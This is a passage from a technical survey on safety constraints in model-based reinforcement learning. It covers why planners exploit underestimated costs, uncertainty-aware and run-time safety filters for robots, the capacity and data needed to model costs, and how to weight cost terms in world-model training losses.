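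MuZero still plays well because its search rarely moves far from familiar actions. The search gives each action a bonus proportional to the probability the policy network assigns it. He et al. made these probabilities equal and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the result would depend more on the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. They also confirmed that the search had smaller prediction errors in Cart Pole when the policy network guided it.

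A safety filter can't favor familiar actions, because it doesn't choose which actions to check. A constrained planner can do so only to a limited extent. If an agent trained for reward nearly always took the short road, the safer long road has the least data, and a search that favors familiar actions will tend to miss it.

Later work has not directly repeated these tests. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) studied the errors that build up during search in Go, Gomoku and Pong. It found that MuZero can play at a superhuman level even when the values it predicts by running the model forward are inaccurate. The search averages values over many positions, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the error of the average stayed within a limited range as the search went deeper. Averaging would not help with a hazard the model leaves out, because every simulated path through it would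 be wrong in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the warning about very different policies in a discussion of drones and network control, but it relies on the earlier study.

He and colleagues tested only fully observable, deterministic environments, and they caution that their conclusions may not apply to methods with additional training losses. They suggest that a model that also learns to reconstruct observations might generalise better from little data, but they did not test this. Their study shows how accuracy can drop outside the training data, but they did not measure constraint costs, so it gives no error rate for a safety constraint.

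### Why planners select underestimated costs

A planner can exceed its budget even if the model's cost errors average out to zero. Suppose that 100 fast policies each have a true cost value of 0.1, and the budget is 0.05. The model predicts 0.1 for 90 of them, 0.2 for five and 0 for the other five, so its average error is zero. There is also a slow policy that is within the budget but earns less reward. The planner rejects the 95 fast policies that appear too costly and picks one of the five whose cost the model underestimates, which has twice the permitted cost.

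Using the model to enforce the budget selects for underestimated costs, because a policy that exceeds the budget can pass only if the model predicts too low a cost for it. Policies that ignore a hazard also tend to earn more reward, so the search for reward favours the ones that passed by mistake.

A more thorough search makes the problem worse. Suppose there are $N$ policies over the budget that would all earn more than the best feasible one, and the model underestimates each policy's cost by enough to accept it with probability $q$, independently of the others. The planner then picks an infeasible policy with probability

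$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If each policy independently has a probability $q = 0.01$ of a prediction error, the chance of at least one error is 1% for a single policy and 63% for 100 policies. A real model's errors are usually correlated, so the exact figures would differ, but the chance would still rise with the number of policies.

A filter that checks one action from a person who has never used the model carries only the 1% risk. But if a task policy keeps proposing actions until the filter accepts one, or learns in training which actions it accepts, the combined system searches for the filter's mistakes as a planner does.

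New experience corrects underestimated costs more reliably than overestimated ones. When the planner acts on an underestimated cost, the robot runs into the hazard and the new data reveal the error. But when the model overestimates a policy's cost, the planner avoids that policy and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. A developer who trains only on a fixed set of recordings gets no new data to correct either error.

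### A safety filter without right turns in its data

Many safety filters contain their own planner. Nakamura and colleagues compute the backup policy by maximising a safety value inside the world model, so the filter can select actions whose safety the model overestimates. Whether this happens depends on what is missing from the data.

Their first experiment used a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. At each step, the car can go straight, turn left or turn right. They trained the world model on 2,000 runs with random steering, using camera images and the car's heading. The resulting filter reached an F1 score of 0.984 (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). It wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. They also started the car from 250 states in which a collision was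 avoidable, and the backup policy kept it safe in 240. A filter with access to the car's true state and dynamics did so in 246.

They then trained a model on data that contained no right turns. The new filter classified a state as unsafe if the car would have to turn right to avoid the obstacle. They show this on a map of the unsafe states but give no error rate.

The mistake is on the cautious side because the safety value is a maximum over the available actions, and removing an action can lower a maximum but never raise it. This holds only if the model is right about the remaining actions and the filter leaves out the missing one. If the filter considers right turns, the network will output a prediction for them that may be too optimistic, and the maximum would then tend to select a right turn. The prediction is just as uncertain when a task policy proposes a right turn.

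Broader data helped in a test on a real robot arm, which had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. One task policy lifted the bag by the wrong end because it had learned from demonstrations in which Nakamura and colleagues secretly sealed the bag. The filter reduced this policy's runs with a spill by 63.6%, although about a quarter of the 15 runs still had one. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

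### Treating uncertainty as failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses the optimistic kind of error. In one example, a car model's training data never include the car entering a certain failure region. When the model simulates a drive into that region, the car jumps out of it to a safe place. A filter computed from such predictions will classify the approach as safe, and its backup policy may steer the car toward the failure region.

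Their method, UNISafe, counts a simulated step as a failure when the model is too uncertain about it. Several networks each predict the next latent from the current latent and action, along with the amount of noise they expect. The method measures how much the predictions disagree beyond that noise. An action whose outcome is random but well represented in the data therefore gets a low uncertainty $u$, and an unfamiliar action should get a high one. The safety margin $\ell(z)$ of a latent $z$ then becomes

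$$\min\left\{ \ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u) \right\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest uncertainty allowed and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative if the latent is a known failure or if the uncertainty is above the threshold. The backup policy learns to avoid both.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to control an error rate. In the car experiments, they chose it so that, with probability at least 95%, a new run from the same source as the training data has uncertainty below the threshold on at least 95% of its steps. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty will be above the threshold whenever a prediction is wrong.

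They trained a car filter on 1,000 expert runs that avoided all unsafe states, plus 50 random runs. The filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe without the uncertainty term and 5% with it. In 181 difficult starts with the car facing the obstacle, the backup policy stayed safe 63% of the time without the term and 82% with it. Over all starting states, most of them easier, the rates were almost equal, at 98% and 97%.

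They also varied the number of random runs and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Random runs added to the data | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter without the uncertainty term | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

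With 500 random runs the uncertainty term made no difference, which suggests that the plain filter's errors came mainly from missing data.

The most direct test of an unfamiliar policy used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs of the Dreamer policy. They then applied the filters to Dreamer and to Diffusion Policy, which had learned by imitating 200 safe runs. The table shows the share of runs that ended in failure.

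| Task policy | No filter | Filter without the uncertainty term | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (source of the model's data) | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Diffusion Policy | 44% | 51% | 15% |

The plain filter made Dreamer safer but made Diffusion Policy fail more often than with no filter. The two policies differ in more than how familiar they are to the model, so this comparison can't isolate the cause, but it does show that a filter tested on one policy may be harmful with another. UNISafe reduced failures for both policies but left more runs unfinished. With Diffusion Policy, 28% of runs timed out, compared with 4% without a filter, but the share of successful runs rose from 52% to 57%.

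Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm playing Jenga replay 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. They had given the plain filter a stricter acceptance threshold to compensate for its inflated safety values.

They also tested LOMPO, an existing method that uses uncertainty in planning. It trains a task policy inside the model and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model is uncertain. The resulting policy failed in 63% of runs on the block task and 95% on a harder version with varied block sizes, weights and friction. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%, probably because a large enough predicted reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas the filter rejects uncertain actions regardless of their predicted reward.

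When even the backup action is too uncertain, Seo and colleagues have the robot stop and request human help. In the Jenga task, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour but stopped when the camera images were very different from the training data.

A prediction can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. Seo and colleagues note that a world model can be imprecise or biased even on familiar data, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In UNISafe, the networks also share one encoder, so they can all agree and still miss a hazard that the encoder represents the same way as a safe state.

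## Estimating what the wider requirement costs in capacity and data

Each cost, policy or possible hazard that a developer adds to the requirement further limits the errors the model can make and still meet it. The model may then have to represent more, and it needs enough data to learn the added quantities accurately.

### How much freedom each function removes

Proposition 2 of the 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues limits how much a model can still get wrong. Take an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and known rewards. A model is then a table of transition probabilities with one row for each state and action. The $S$ entries in a row sum to 1, so the table has $(S-1)SA$ free numbers. If the model has to match $k$ linearly independent functions under each of $m$ independent policies, the number of dimensions in which it can still vary is at most

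$$S(SA - mk)$$

Each pair of a policy and a function gives one equation per state, so $m$ and $k$ multiply. The policies must be independent in every state, meaning that no policy's action probabilities there are a weighted combination of the others'. The paper's formal definition only requires this in at least one state, which is too weak for the proof because two policies that differ in a single state give hardly more equations than one policy does. Constant policies, one per action, meet the stricter condition.

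Suppose there are 100 states and 4 actions, so the table starts with 39,600 free numbers. The developer uses the four constant policies, so $m = 4$, and requires the model to match the reward value functions of ten policies. At most $100 \times (400 - 40) = 36{,}000$ dimensions remain. Adding ten independent cost value functions lowers this to 32,000. The costs have removed another 4,000 dimensions, but most of the table is still free. (The exact figures are 400 lower if no combination of the functions is constant, because the bound ignores the fact that rows sum to 1.)

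Proper value equivalence removes fewer dimensions, because the model only has to match each policy's own values. With the four constant policies, one reward and one cost, each of the model's 400 rows must satisfy two equations, which leaves 38,800 dimensions.

### From freedom to capacity

These figures count the ways a model can still be wrong. They don't measure the size needed, which depends on the simplest model that meets the requirement. Suppose every action in every state leads to the same probability distribution over next states. Requiring a match on all functions then rules out every model but one, yet that model only has to store a single row of 100 probabilities.

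A better measure of capacity for a table is its rank, the number of independent rows it contains. The following estimate extends the paper's approach and is not a result in it. Let $P_a$ be the true $S \times S$ transition matrix for action $a$. Put the $k$ functions to be matched, one of them a constant, into the columns of a matrix $V$. If the columns are linearly independent, there is a $k \times S$ matrix $K$ with $KV = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Now define the model's transition matrix as

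$$\tilde P_a = (P_a V)\,K$$

Multiplying by $V$ gives $\tilde P_a V = P_a V$, so the model has the right average for every function in $V$. Its rank is at most $k$ because it is the product of an $S \times k$ matrix and a $k \times S$ matrix. Its rows sum to 1 because the constant function is among the matched functions.

Adding $q$ cost functions adds at most $q$ columns to $V$, so it raises the rank by at most $q$. A cost function that is a linear combination of the others does not raise the rank. A filter that checks one action before a fixed backup policy takes over needs one cost function, so it raises the rank by at most 1.

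The matrix $P_a V$ contains $k$ expected values for each state, and all actions can share the same $K$. So with 100 states and 4 actions, the model stores $500k$ numbers.

| Functions matched for all four actions | Freedom left, at most | Rank that is enough | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reward value functions | 36,000 | 11 | 5,500 |
| The same and 10 cost value functions | 32,000 | 21 | 10,500 |
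| Every function | 0 | 100 | 40,000 (the full table) |

Adding the ten constraint costs nearly doubles the storage, but the total is still about a quarter of the full table. One cost would add only 500 numbers.

The rank does not directly determine a neural network's size. For example, a network can learn the rule "this action moves the robot one square north" with few parameters, even though the corresponding matrix has nearly full rank. The estimate is more useful as a warning about models with a tight bottleneck, where each added function has to share the same few dimensions.

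### Models that have to use real probabilities

The matrix $\tilde P_a$ can have negative entries. This doesn't matter for computing the average of a matched function, but a program can't draw a next state with probability −0.25. A model that has to produce valid probabilities may need a higher rank.

A four-state example shows the difference. The states have reward values 0, 1, 0 and 1 and cost values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the action leaves the robot where it is. A model that has to match only the reward values can send the robot from the third state to the first and from the fourth to the second, so its transition matrix needs only two different rows and has rank 2. If the model also has to match the costs, a robot in the first state must end up with reward value 0 and cost value 0, and only the first state has both. The same reasoning applies to the other three states, so the model needs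 the full identity matrix, and the added cost raises the required rank from 2 to 4.

The construction above gets by with rank 3. One such matrix has the first row

$$(0.75,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ -0.25)$$

which gives the right averages, 0 for reward and 0 for cost. But the absolute weights add up to 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an update can multiply an error by up to 1.35 instead of shrinking it, so the earlier bounds on cost-value errors no longer apply.

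In models built from real probabilities, the state and action often determine the probabilities of a few latent outcomes, each with its own distribution over next states. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) connects these latent-variable models with low-rank transition matrices, which it shows to be significantly more general than earlier formulations. A developer who plans by sampling next states should therefore treat "one more rank per cost" as optimistic.

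### When any state might be hazardous

All of this assumes that the developer knows the costs when training the model. If the operator instead names the hazard later, and it could be any single state, the model has to match the cost value of every possible single-state hazard.

Take the constant policy for action $a$. For each state $j$, imagine a cost of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and put the resulting cost value functions side by side as the columns of a matrix $C_a$. The Bellman equations for all these costs together are $C_a = I + \gamma P_a C_a$, so

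$$C_a = (I - \gamma P_a)^{-1}$$

A model that matches all these cost values, with the right immediate costs, has the same matrix:

$$(I - \gamma \tilde P_a)^{-1} = (I - \gamma P_a)^{-1}$$

Inverting both sides gives $\tilde P_a = P_a$ whenever $\gamma > 0$. A model that matches the cost values of one constant policy per action must therefore be the true model. With 100 states and 4 actions, this means matching 400 cost value functions.

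Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for a single reward, more than one model is generally properly value-equivalent, even when the models must match the values of all policies. Those values all come from the same reward, whereas here each hazard concerns a different state. A developer who wants one model to work for any later safety constraint therefore needs, in effect, an accurate model of the whole environment.

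A list of the states that could be hazardous makes the requirement much smaller. If only five of the 100 states are on it, the model has to match five cost functions under each of the four constant policies, which leaves 37,600 dimensions free.

### Setting the constraint at run time

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) tried to let the user specify the hazard after training. The user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. The encoder turns the image into a latent, which the safety filter takes as an extra input. The filter treats the current state as a failure if its latent is similar enough to the image's.

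A world model's own latents were a poor measure of similarity, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network, the projector, to map them into a space where similarity reflects closeness to the failure. They used conformal prediction to set the similarity threshold from image pairs that a user considers alike. They then trained the filter inside the world model, each time using a random image from the training data as the constraint.

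AnySafe was tested on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular region. Its world model learned from 4,000 runs with random steering and no failure labels. From starting states where the car could avoid the region, the backup policy kept it safe 92.4% of the time. A filter trained for one fixed region scored 90.8%, but its test was less varied because the region was always in the centre. A filter for variable constraints that had access to the car's true position and heading scored 98.8%. Without the projector, AnySafe scored 83.6%.

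A model that keeps only what identifies the hazard can lose information the filter needs. In another variant, Agrawal and colleagues gave the filter the projected latents in place of the originals, for both the current state and the constraint. The safe rate fell to 50.4%. The projector had learned from distances between car positions and had dropped the car's heading, which the filter needs to predict whether the car will hit the region.

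An experiment with a real robot arm sweeping objects across a table compared one AnySafe filter with three fixed filters, each trained for a different region. When the constraint image showed objects between two of those regions, only the AnySafe filter detected the danger.

This is good evidence that a filter can handle a family of related constraints, but the result for unknown hazards still holds. The method works only for images like those the world model saw in training, and only if the latent preserves what the image shows. It also depends on dense labels, which were true positions in the car test and the objects' pixel coordinates in the table test. Someone therefore had to decide in advance that position was what would matter. The statistical guarantee covers only the similarity measure, so errors in the filter's predictions can still let the robot enter the forbidden region.

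### Modelling everything by likelihood

If the hazard is unknown, going back to maximum likelihood and trying to predict everything would work with unlimited capacity and data. A limited model has to predict some things less accurately, and training it by maximum likelihood may leave it inaccurate on details that matter for safety.

The proof of Proposition 3 in the 2020 paper uses a deliberately restricted model with one parameter per state. The parameter sets the probability of staying put, and the model divides the rest equally among the other states. In an invented example, a robot stays where it is with probability 0.6, rolls into a safe bay with probability 0.1 and enters a hazardous area with probability 0.3. The likelihood fit gets the staying probability right but gives the other two outcomes 0.2 each, so it understates the hazard by a third. Setting the staying probability to 0.4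 would give the hazard its true probability of 0.3, and therefore the right cost, but would lower the likelihood.

Training a model for its intended use can help even when no exact match is possible. In another of the paper's examples, the planner should choose the action more likely to keep it in the current state. The true probabilities of staying are 0.6 for the first action and 0.4 for the second. The likelihood model gives 0.3 and 0.4, so the planner picks the wrong action. The value-equivalent model can't reach 0.6 for the first action either, but it gives 0.5, which is enough for the planner to pick the right one.

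Grimm and colleagues also compared the two approaches in experiments that are now dated but still directly test limited capacity. They used a four-room grid with 68 states, a ball-catching game with 250 states, and cart-pole, and collected a million transitions in each with a random policy. In the two small worlds, they limited the rank of the transition matrices and built them from factors that were also probability matrices, which ruled out negative entries. The value-equivalent models had to match either the value functions of randomly generated policies or the features the planner used to represent values.

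Over 30 runs, planning with the value-equivalent models earned more reward than planning with the likelihood models, and the advantage was greatest under the tightest limits. The cart-pole result was similar, although its baseline minimised the squared error of the next state instead of maximising likelihood. None of the experiments had a constraint. They support devoting limited capacity to the quantities a planner will use, and it is reasonable to expect the same for a known cost. They provide little evidence about an unknown hazard, because a developer cannot include its cost value among the quantities the model must match.

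### Why likelihood can neglect a small hazard

Likelihood training includes the hazard, whereas a reward-equivalent model may omit it. But the likelihood loss that Grimm and colleagues compare with their own averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence over the data, so a rare event contributes little to it.

Suppose a collision has probability 0.001 and the model predicts 0.00001, a hundredth of the true figure. The divergence is about 0.0036. Suppose also that a harmless event, such as which of two identical doors opens, has probability 0.5 and the model predicts 0.55. The divergence is about 0.0050. If both situations are equally common in the data, a model with the capacity to correct only one of these errors lowers its loss more by correcting the door prediction. If the situation with the collision risk makes up only 1% of the data, its error adds only about 0.000036 to the average loss.

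A predicted probability of exactly 0 would give an infinite loss if the collision appears in the data, so likelihood prevents the model from ruling out a recorded hazard. The model can still severely underestimate the hazard's probability. The general guarantee that a good likelihood fit limits value errors is too loose to prevent this. For the probability of a single event, the error is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A divergence of 0.0036 therefore guarantees only that the predicted collision probability is within about 0.042 of the true probability, which is 42 times the true probability.

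Hazards can also take up little of the image. In a 128 by 128 image, an obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels covers 0.6% of the area. If the loss adds up errors over pixels, a slightly wrong shade across the background can easily add more to it than a missing obstacle.

### The data for more objectives

The same recorded transitions can serve a reward and several costs, so the data requirement does not have to double with each new cost. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, quantifies this for a learner that knows $m$ reward functions and must later find a nearly optimal policy for any weighting of them. Up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the number of transitions needed in the worst case grows as

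$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ 1 + \ln m\}$$

where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted loss in value. A developer can include a cost $c$ between 0 and 1 by treating $1-c$ as another reward. The weightings then cover every penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ with $\lambda \ge 0$, apart from a change of scale and a constant.

The last factor is 1 for one reward, about 1.7 for one reward and one cost, and about 4 for 20 objectives. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) gave an earlier bound that grew in proportion to the number of objectives, up to the number of states, which would make the factor 20 for 20 objectives. Its setting was different because the learner had to collect whole runs instead of querying whichever states it chose. The paper also gave a lower bound with the same growth, but Wang reports that a lemma used to prove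 it does not hold as stated.

If the reward could be anything, the factor is $S$, or 100 in the running example. The model therefore needs little extra data or capacity to preserve a few known constraint costs, but much more of both if the cost is unknown.

The theorem describes how the required number of samples grows, but the constant in its proven upper bound is over a million, so the bound is a poor guide to actual sample sizes. It also assumes a simulator that can sample every state and action equally often, and it covers weighted sums without a budget. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ may matter more for safety than the number of costs. A budget of 0.05 needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$ than a reward value of 10 does, and reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold takes 100 times as many transitions.

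### Counting a rare event

The frequency of the hazard sets a more basic limit. If an event has probability $p$ and a developer estimates it from $n$ independent transitions, the standard error as a share of $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

To estimate the probability of a 1-in-1,000 event with a relative standard error of 20%, $n$ must be about 25,000 transitions, in which the event occurs about 25 times. An outcome with probability 0.5 needs only 25 transitions for the same relative accuracy, so a model can predict ordinary rewards well long before it has useful information about the hazard. If two standard errors must fit within 20%, the hazard requires about 100,000 transitions.

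A transition counts only if the robot took the action in question in a state where the hazard could follow. If 1% of the recorded transitions qualify, the developer needs 2.5 million in total. In the four-room grid, a million transitions spread evenly over 68 states and 4 actions would give about 3,700 for each state-action pair, and a 1-in-1,000 hazard would occur fewer than four times on average. With only 1,000 qualifying transitions, the hazard would have a 37% chance of not occurring at all.

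Neither likelihood nor value-equivalent training avoids this, since both learn the frequency from the same transitions. A network can pool data from similar states, such as wet floors in different aisles. It then needs fewer transitions from each aisle if the risks are the same, but it underestimates the risk in the more dangerous aisle if they differ.

A developer can also collect more data where the hazard is likely. They can choose the starting states and actions without distorting the probability of what follows, but selecting runs by their outcome does distort it. If a developer keeps every transition that ends in a collision and one in ten of the others, a 1-in-1,000 collision will look like about 1 in 100. Giving each retained harmless transition ten times the weight in training corrects this.

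## Training a model that carries the cost

A developer who has recorded enough examples of the hazard still has to train the model to represent the cost. The usual way is to add cost terms to a loss like MuZero's. The developer must then choose how much weight to give those terms and which parts of the network they train.

### The joint loss

The recordings now have to include costs as well as rewards. As in MuZero, the encoder $h$ produces the first latent, and the dynamics function $f$ runs forward from there on the recorded actions:

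$$\hat z_0 = h(o_0), \qquad \hat z_{k+1} = f(\hat z_k, a_k)$$

At each step, small networks called heads predict the reward $\hat r_k$, the reward value $\hat v^r_k$, the cost $\hat c_k$ and the cost value $\hat v^c_k$. The loss adds up their errors:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \rho^k \Big[ w_r\,\ell(\hat r_k, r_k) + w_v\,\ell(\hat v^r_k, y^r_k) + w_c\,\ell(\hat c_k, c_k) + w_u\,\ell(\hat v^c_k, y^c_k) + w_z \left\| \hat z_{k+1} - \text{sg}(h(o_{k+1})) \right\|^2 \Big]$$

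The weights $w$ set the importance of each term, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, reduces the influence of later steps. The last term, the consistency loss, pulls each predicted latent towards the latent of the actual next observation. The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat the observation's latent as a fixed target.

Apart from the explicit weights, this is the loss of SPOWL, the system in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. Its target for the cost value is

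$$y^c_k = c_k + \gamma\, \bar v^c(z_{k+1}, a_{k+1})$$

where $\bar v^c$ is a slowly updated copy of the cost-value head, $z_{k+1}$ is the next latent and $a_{k+1}$ is the action that the current policy would take there. With $K = 3$, a hazard ten steps away never appears in the immediate-cost term, but it does reach the cost-value term, because the targets pass it back one step at a time.

The cost value is that of whichever policy supplies $a_{k+1}$. A developer who also needs the cost value of a backup policy can add another head whose targets use the backup policy's actions.

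The gradient of the cost-prediction error at step $k$ passes back through the cost head, $k$ uses of the dynamics function and the encoder, so training adjusts all three to reduce that error. Applying sg to the latent before it enters the cost heads stops the gradient there. The heads still learn to predict costs, but the cost error no longer affects the encoder or the dynamics function.

### Correct costs on the wrong states

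Adding an accurate predictor of the immediate cost isn't enough. On the two roads, even a perfect hazard detector didn't help, because the model never predicted the flood. Training a cost predictor only on latents of real observations doesn't correct this, because its errors don't update the dynamics function.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, give an exact formula for the resulting error. Their system, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents inside a world model that predicts each agent's cost. For a fixed policy run for $H$ steps from the same start, the real discounted cost minus the model's is

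$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t) \right)$$

$B_c$ is the average error of the cost head on the states that the real system visits. $B_V$ is the error that wrong transitions cause in the model's prediction of the remaining cost. On the short road with a perfect cost head, $B_c$ is 0. The remaining cost after the first step averages 0.2 over the real next states and 0 over the predicted ones, so $B_V$ is 0.2. The total error is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, which equals the whole cost value.

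CA-MAMBA's cost heads are accurate on average. On three tasks in which agents jointly move a simulated robot and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit, the average gap between predicted and real cost was between 0.001 and 0.004 per step. These gaps compare batch averages, so they can hide errors on individual states. If 5% of steps have a cost of 1, a head that always predicts 0.05 has no bias but is useless for choosing actions. Shmueli and Shperberg say that they have not yet measured how well the heads detect rare costly steps.

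The costs that the policy trains on were much less accurate. Over windows of 14 predicted steps, the model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. In a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight, where the cost is the number of allied units lost, it predicted 0.73 when the real figure was 1.08, about a third too low. Errors in the predicted transitions are a more likely cause than the cost head, because the cost head's bias there was less than 1% of the real cost, while the estimated transition error was clearly positive in all three runs.

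On one of the robot tasks, the model's predictions were also about a third too low, but the shortfall ranged from 4% to 68% across three runs. The estimated one-step errors were too small to explain the shortfall.

The training method may contribute to this. The cost heads learn from latents that include information from the current observation. CA-MAMBA has no observations during simulation, so another part of the network predicts the next latent. That part learns to match the observed latents in general, but the cost loss does not train its predictions directly.

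The joint loss avoids this gap by applying the cost terms to predicted latents, so the dynamics function has to preserve the information the cost heads need. However, the dynamics function still may not learn to predict a flood. In SPOWL, it predicts a single latent for each action. After the agent takes the short road, the consistency loss is lowest when that latent is the average of the possible outcomes, a fifth of the way from "clear" to "flooded". The cost head can learn to output 0.2 for this latent, which makes the cost value correct. A safety filter would have to use this output, because the model still doesn't predict a flooded latent.

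### Giving rare costs enough weight

When costs are rare, the cost terms in the loss can be too small to affect the latent. If one transition in 1,000 has a cost of 1 and the loss is half the squared error, a head that always predicts 0 has an average loss of only 0.0005, so perfect prediction can't lower the total loss by more than that.

Other loss terms can outweigh such a small gain. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) includes a penalty, with weight 0.1, for latents that are hard to predict from the past. Suppose a hazard strikes at random in 1 of 1,000 transitions and affects neither the reward nor a noticeable part of the image. Even if the model predicts the hazard's probability perfectly, recording each occurrence in the latent adds an average of 0.0079 to the penalty, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, or 0.00079 after weighting. The gain in cost prediction is at most 0.0005,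 so the total loss is lower if the encoder drops the hazard. At a probability of 0.2, the gain would be 0.08 and the weighted penalty 0.05, so the encoder would keep it.

The simplest remedy is to raise $w_c$, the weight on the whole cost term. A weight of 10 raises the possible gain to 0.005, well above the penalty, without changing which cost prediction is best for a given latent. Using cross-entropy also helps. It scores the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome, and it makes the possible gain 0.0079 even at a weight of 1. SPOWL uses cross-entropy over numerical bins for its costs and cost values.

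Weighting only the hazardous examples changes the prediction. If each counts 100 times, a cost head will learn a hazard probability of about 0.091 instead of 0.001. The developer can correct this afterwards by dividing the predicted odds by 100.

Resampling solves a different problem, which is that many training batches contain no hazard. Huang and colleagues train on batches of 64 sequences of 16 steps, or 1,024 transitions. A 1-in-1,000 hazard would be missing from about 36% of batches if it occurred independently at each step, and from more if hazardous steps came in clusters. The developer can draw hazardous transitions 100 times as often, so that nearly every batch includes one. To correct for the oversampling, the developer gives each of these transitions a hundredth of the weight in every term of the loss.

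The choice of loss can also make a model underestimate large, rare costs. Shmueli and Shperberg use squared error for small errors and absolute error for large ones, a common way to limit the influence of outliers. Suppose a cost of 10 occurs with probability 0.1, and the loss switches to absolute error at the usual threshold of 1. The best prediction under this loss is about 0.11, although the expected cost is 1. A cost that is always 0 or 1, like the one for speeding, avoids this problem because the errors stay in the squared range.

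*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* reports that an imbalance between safe and unsafe transitions slowed cost learning, and that early cost predictions over short horizons were too optimistic. Developers should therefore check cost predictions separately before relying on them, even if the reward predictions are good.

### Three places for the cost signal

The cost can train a predictor on top of a frozen latent, the shared model itself, or a separate safety encoder. (The comparison below follows from how the losses work and is not a measured result.)

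A predictor on a frozen latent is the cheapest option, and the only one if the developer can't retrain the model. No weight in the model changes, so the reward predictions stay exactly as they were. With squared error, the best possible output is the average cost of all the situations that share a latent:

$$\hat c(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[c \mid z\right]$$

If the encoder gives the flooded and clear endings of the short road the same latent, the predictor outputs 0.2 for both. A larger predictor can extract information that the latent holds in a complicated form, but it can't distinguish situations that share a latent.

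The developer should train the cost predictor on latents that the dynamics function predicts several steps ahead, as well as on latents of real observations. Otherwise, it may output 0 when a predicted latent no longer encodes the hazard. With this training, it learns the average cost for such latents, which is imprecise but doesn't falsely suggest that there is no hazard.

If the cost terms train the shared model, the encoder can learn to distinguish any hazard that the sensors detect and the data contain, but the reward predictions may get worse. For example, a small increase in one network parameter might lower the reward loss by 1 unit and raise the cost loss by 2. With equal weighting, training would decrease that parameter, making the reward predictions worse. If the cost loss is instead weighted by $w_c = 0.25$, training would increase the parameter and make the cost predictions worse.

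Such conflicts should matter less in a larger model, which can store the two kinds of information separately. Some features also serve both purposes. An obstacle's position, for example, affects both the length of a route and the chance of a collision.

A separate safety encoder, with its own dynamics function, keeps the cost terms separate from the reward model. It can learn the same hazards as a shared model but needs more memory and computation. It may also have little to learn from, because if nearly all costs are 0, an encoder that gives every observation the same latent satisfies the consistency loss perfectly and the cost terms almost perfectly. In that case, the safety encoder needs a richer training signal, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or a reconstruction of the observation.

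Separate models for reward and cost also can't show which rewards and costs occur together. A planner with a budget on expected cost doesn't need this information, because it uses the two values separately. But a delivery robot's planner needs it if it counts only the effort spent on successful trips.

Simulating the policy in the safety model is harder if the policy takes the reward model's latent as input. The simulation then requires both models, and their predictions can diverge in an unpredictable environment. For example, the policy might speed up because the road is clear in the reward model, while the same road is flooded in the safety model. A filter that checks one proposed action and then switches to a backup policy avoids this problem if the backup policy uses only the safety model's latent.

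A developer can also freeze the existing latent and train a small additional latent for the cost. The cost heads can use both latents, while the reward heads keep using the old one.

### SafeDreamer and SPOWL

SafeDreamer and SPOWL both train the shared model on cost, but only SafeDreamer also trains it to reconstruct observations. SafeDreamer adds a cost head to DreamerV3, an existing world model, and gives the observation, reward and cost terms in the loss a weight of 1.0 each. It trains the heads for reward value and cost value in a separate step. One version of SafeDreamer uses the model to compare action sequences before each move, and another uses it to train a policy in advance.

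Huang and colleagues tested the system in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. On five tasks with camera images, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained world-model method, and incurred 94.3% less cost. In a car-racing game that adds a cost for every step in which a wheel skids, it scored 763 with a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 scored 775 with a cost of 580. On a harder racetrack, it reduced the cost from 56.4 to 0.43, but its reward fell from 32.2 to 25.3.

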